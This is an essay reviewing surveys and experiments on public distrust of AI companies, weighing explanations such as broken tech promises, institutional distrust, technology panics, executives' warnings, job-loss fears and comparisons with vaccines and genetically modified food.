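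In the largest of these studies, *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 11,259 people gave in autumn 2024. People who felt that technology connected them to others consistently trusted AI and the big technology companies more. Feeling competent with technology mattered only in some countries. People with positive attitudes to AI also trusted it more, but a positive attitude and trust are nearly the same thing. Everyone in the sample already used technology that relies on AI, so the study left out people who avoid it, some perhaps out of distrust.

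Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, linked Americans' concerns about AI to their gender, their experience of chatbots, their general trust in science, and whether they preferred caution to unrestricted innovation. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and found that general scepticism about technology was an important predictor of attitudes toward AI. They measured this scepticism by combining discomfort with new technology, cynicism about the people who develop it, and opposition to using technology to solve social problems.

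All of these findings are correlations, and bad experiences with AI could also make people distrust corporations. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that general values shape views of AI and not the reverse. That was reasonable in 2021, when few people thought much about AI, but it is less so now. The surveys also measured distrust of companies but not its cause, so someone who remembered Zuckerberg's promises and someone who disliked all big firms on principle could get the same score.

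### What an experiment would have to do

An experiment could test the theory directly by randomly assigning participants to read one of three equally long articles, about promises that earlier technology companies broke, promises that companies kept, or an unrelated subject. Researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted AI companies. If memories of the record affect trust, the three groups should give different answers.

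Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes a similar experiment with different reading material. The researchers gave 744 Americans news articles about AI advances in language, medicine and personal relationships, and gave 747 others articles on the same subjects that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less. The gap was largest for relationships and smallest for medicine, where it mainly reflected less excitement about AI rather than fear of it.

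If people had come to distrust innovation in general, they should have distrusted both sets of articles, so something about AI itself seems to matter. But the articles were not well matched. On language, one group read about ChatGPT, a commercial product, while the other read about how babies learn to talk. Some of the gap may therefore be distrust of companies, as Amodei would expect.

Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's own experiment casts some doubt on Amodei's remark about cancer. They showed 1,350 people pairs of arguments, one for AI and one against, and asked which was more convincing. The arguments against AI did slightly better overall, but the most convincing of the ten arguments was that AI could speed up medical research and improve diagnosis. People may find that argument persuasive but still not believe it from a company that wants their money.

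### Distrust of everything

Americans' distrust of AI companies might simply be part of their general distrust of institutions. Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, makes a version of this argument in The Manila Times. Most people can't judge whether an AI system is safe, so they rely on the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it. Woods notes that at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans, and that people in those countries are far more excited about AI.

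This helps to explain the differences between countries, though Woods chose only four countries, all of which fit. It explains changes over time less well, since confidence in American institutions had been falling for decades by 2015, when technology companies were still popular. It also can't explain why the same people trust banks with technology far more than they trust politicians.

People's general values don't determine their opinions either. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that people with the same outlook can view AI differently depending on what they think it stands for. For example, a traditionalist may welcome it as a source of national strength. This may partly explain why Republicans have come to trust AI companies more under Trump.

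### A panic every generation

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this study and compares it with present worries about social media. In Orben's account, parents and journalists become alarmed about a new medium, and politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last medium, so they start again. By the time they have learned something useful, public concern has moved to a newer medium.

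People who distrust AI because of past broken promises must remember them, whereas Orben's cycle of panics depends on society forgetting how the last panic turned out. Mosco similarly thought each generation forgets the last one's hopes. The jump in American concern about AI after ChatGPT came out looks like the start of such a cycle.

Social media fits the cycle badly. Panics about novels, radio and comic books faded as people got used to them, but social media is still unpopular after twenty years. Orben's main complaint is that research arrives too late to tell which alarms are justified. She doesn't claim that every alarm is false, and a real harm could start the same cycle as an imaginary one.

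### Did AI's own leaders frighten people?

Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, has argued for much of 2026 that AI executives are scaring the public. In July he told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). By September he was calling the warnings "irresponsible" on CBS. He thought that those who made them must have "ulterior reasons", though he said he did not know what these were (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Huang accepts that concerns about safety are legitimate, but he also has a financial reason to play down the warnings, because Nvidia sells more chips if people adopt AI quickly.

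A company's warnings about its own product could well do unusual damage, because nobody expects a seller to criticise what it sells. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines found that naming a fear about themselves did more harm than silence. Amodei replies that honesty about risks is no worse for trust than ignoring them and may be better. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he also blames social media for spreading his gloomiest remarks and leaving out the hopeful ones. He thereby concedes much of the criticism, since a person who saw only the gloomy remarks would still be frightened.

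The polls give Huang some support. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. American concern about AI jumped in the year to that summer, but ChatGPT was released during the same period, and it is unclear from the polls how much each contributed. Concern then levelled off, although the warnings continued. Most Americans are unfamiliar with Amodei, so any effect he had must have come through news stories that they didn't connect with him.

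Huang's explanation does not fit social media. No head of a social media company ever told the public that the product might end civilisation. Zuckerberg promised only benefits, yet social media became even less popular than AI.

### The fear of losing work

Many people had a more ordinary reason to dislike AI, which was that they expected it to cut jobs, before the warnings about jobs reached their height. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Among the 3,304 who answered without reading any political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to step in. Amodei made his best-known forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, in May 2025.

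These opinions did not depend on much technical knowledge. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, and most people overestimated how many robots their country's factories used. But someone who doesn't understand how a machine works can still expect an employer to use it to save on wages.

To test how far messages could change people's minds, the researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an invented political statement that was hopeful about AI, gloomy about it or balanced. The gloomy statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the hopeful one lowered it by 2.6. If 64% wanted action to begin with, about 71% would want it after the gloomy statement and 61% after the hopeful one. So Huang is right that gloomy talk has an effect, but most people wanted politicians to act before hearing any.

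The experiment also suggests why AI has not yet divided the parties. The gloomy and hopeful statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite outlook, so both brought opinions closer together. The hopeful and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The survey did not measure trust in companies, so it can't show that the fear of losing work causes distrust of them.

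Studies of factory robots show that machines can change people's politics without making them hostile to machines. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, covers 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. A worker's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because robots may already have pushed the worker out of a better one. The researchers therefore used age, sex and education to estimate which job each person would probably have held before the robots came, and how easily robots could do it. People who were more exposed were more likely to vote for the radical right and less satisfied with their government and democracy.

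The American results are similar. In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 where firms had installed more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Few politicians campaigned against robots, so these voters mostly heard about immigration and foreign trade, whereas the threshing-machine rioters of 1830 had blamed the machines.

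Job losses also poorly explain which technologies people like. Computers took over much routine office work after 1980, yet Americans rate them higher than any other technology YouGov asked about. People may fear AI more because it threatens the jobs of graduates as well as clerks, or because its job losses, unlike those from computers, are still to come.

People can already see some of AI's drawbacks near their homes. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, 71% of Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

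### Why one lie outweighs years of good service

The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a reason people might distrust an industry that keeps most of its promises. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 college students to imagine a nuclear power plant near their community and rate how much each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers. The students said bad news would lower their trust much more than good news would raise it. If each kept promise raised trust in a company by one point and each broken promise lowered it by ten, a company that kept nine promises out of ten would lose one point overall.

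Slovic gave several reasons for this. An accident or a lie is a definite event that people hear about, while a year of safe operation makes no news. People also believe bad news more readily than good. Someone who distrusts a company avoids it, and so misses the experiences that might change their mind. In Slovic's study, the only good news that had much effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had joined a board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

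These were students reacting to an imaginary plant, and later studies found that the asymmetry depends on what people thought beforehand. George Cvetkovich and colleagues reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) that people who already trusted the nuclear industry judged both good and bad news about it more favourably. People may have judged technology companies in the same way until 2015. Russia then ran a social media campaign during the 2016 election, and in 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. A few scandals like these could plausibly undo years of goodwill, and they happened during the gap in Pew's figures, when most of the decline took place.

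### Genetically modified food and vaccines

Vaccines have one of the best records of kept promises, but public opinion of them suggests that keeping promises is not enough to win trust. American doctors reported around half a million measles cases a year before the vaccine arrived in 1963, and by 2000 the disease had stopped spreading in the United States. Yet the share of Americans who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, according to figures Woods cites. In the 2024 Gallup poll, the share was 63% among Democrats and 26% among Republicans.

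Woods attributes the decline more to falling trust in institutions than to new evidence. Many sceptics think that drug companies put profit before safety and that regulators serve the industry. They can cite real scandals, such as the marketing of opioid painkillers, although these have no bearing on whether the measles vaccine works. According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee made the same point in reply to Amodei. She wrote that drug companies constantly deliver advances but remain among the least trusted because people also judge them on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. Distrust has changed what people say much more than how they act, since more than nine in ten American children still start school with their measles vaccinations.

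The public and scientists disagree more about genetically modified food. In 2014, 88% of the scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Woods's comparison with 2020, when the public figure was 27%, is misleading because the 2020 survey let people answer that they did not know enough, and about a third did. The share who called the food unsafe also fell, from 57% to 38%, so opinion may not have worsened.

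Europe's reaction to genetically modified food in the 1990s fits the broken-promise theory better than almost any other case. The British government had assured people for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 it announced that mad cow disease had probably infected humans. The first American genetically modified soya arrived in European ports later that year. The soya had nothing to do with the disease, but shoppers had just seen an official assurance about food safety prove unreliable.

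The distrust also had other causes. The genetically modified soya tolerated a weedkiller, which saved farmers work and earned money for the seed company Monsanto, but shoppers gained nothing they would notice. They could not easily avoid it, because processors mixed it with ordinary soya. By contrast, people with diabetes know what they gain from insulin and agree to take it, and they have injected insulin made by genetically modified bacteria since 1982 with hardly any protest.

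### Why computers and not social media?

A good explanation of distrust has to account for why people like some technologies, such as computers, and dislike others, such as social media and AI.

| Explanation | Computers | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of broken promises | Poor fit: gains in output came late | Fits | Fits |
| Distrust of all institutions | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
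| Panic over anything new | Fits, since they are old | Poor fit after twenty years | Fits |
| Warnings from the industry's leaders | Fits: there were few | Poor fit: there were hardly any | Fits |
| Expected job loss | Poor fit: they replaced office workers | Poor fit | Fits |
| Bad experience with a few large companies | Fits | Fits | Fits if people carry the distrust over |

Television doesn't fit well with the theory that decades of broken promises caused the distrust. Its promoters promised education and mostly delivered entertainment with advertisements, yet most Americans think it has been good for society. Computers disappointed economists for years before they raised output. People don't seem to hold broken promises against a technology they enjoy or find useful.

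Bad experience with a few large companies best fits the evidence. It explains why trust fell in the late 2010s, when Facebook's scandals were in the news, and why Americans still like the internet while they dislike the companies that dominate it. People may have carried this distrust over to AI, but that is less certain. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff found a correlation between views of social media and views of AI, which suggests that they have, and Meta, Google and Elon Musk are prominent in both. But the correlation could have another cause, since lonely people also dislike both.

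Choice probably matters too. Schepman and Rodway point out that people decide for themselves whether to buy a laptop, while employers, companies and governments make many of the decisions to introduce AI. The insulin and the soya differ in the same way. Even on social media, which nobody has to join, the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok did not feel very free to leave on their own. A voter who distrusts AI may therefore object less to the technology than to having no say in it. This fits O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results, in which people who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used but no less keen to have it regulated. Those results suggest that if Anthropic did help to cure cancer, people would welcome the cure and still want the company regulated.

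The change among young adults is the hardest to interpret. Americans under 30 have become much warier of AI. They were children or teenagers when Zuckerberg made his promises in 2012, so few of them remember believing him. But they grew up using his products and are now looking for the entry-level jobs that Amodei said AI might eliminate. Either would be a good reason for distrust, and the polls don't show which matters more.
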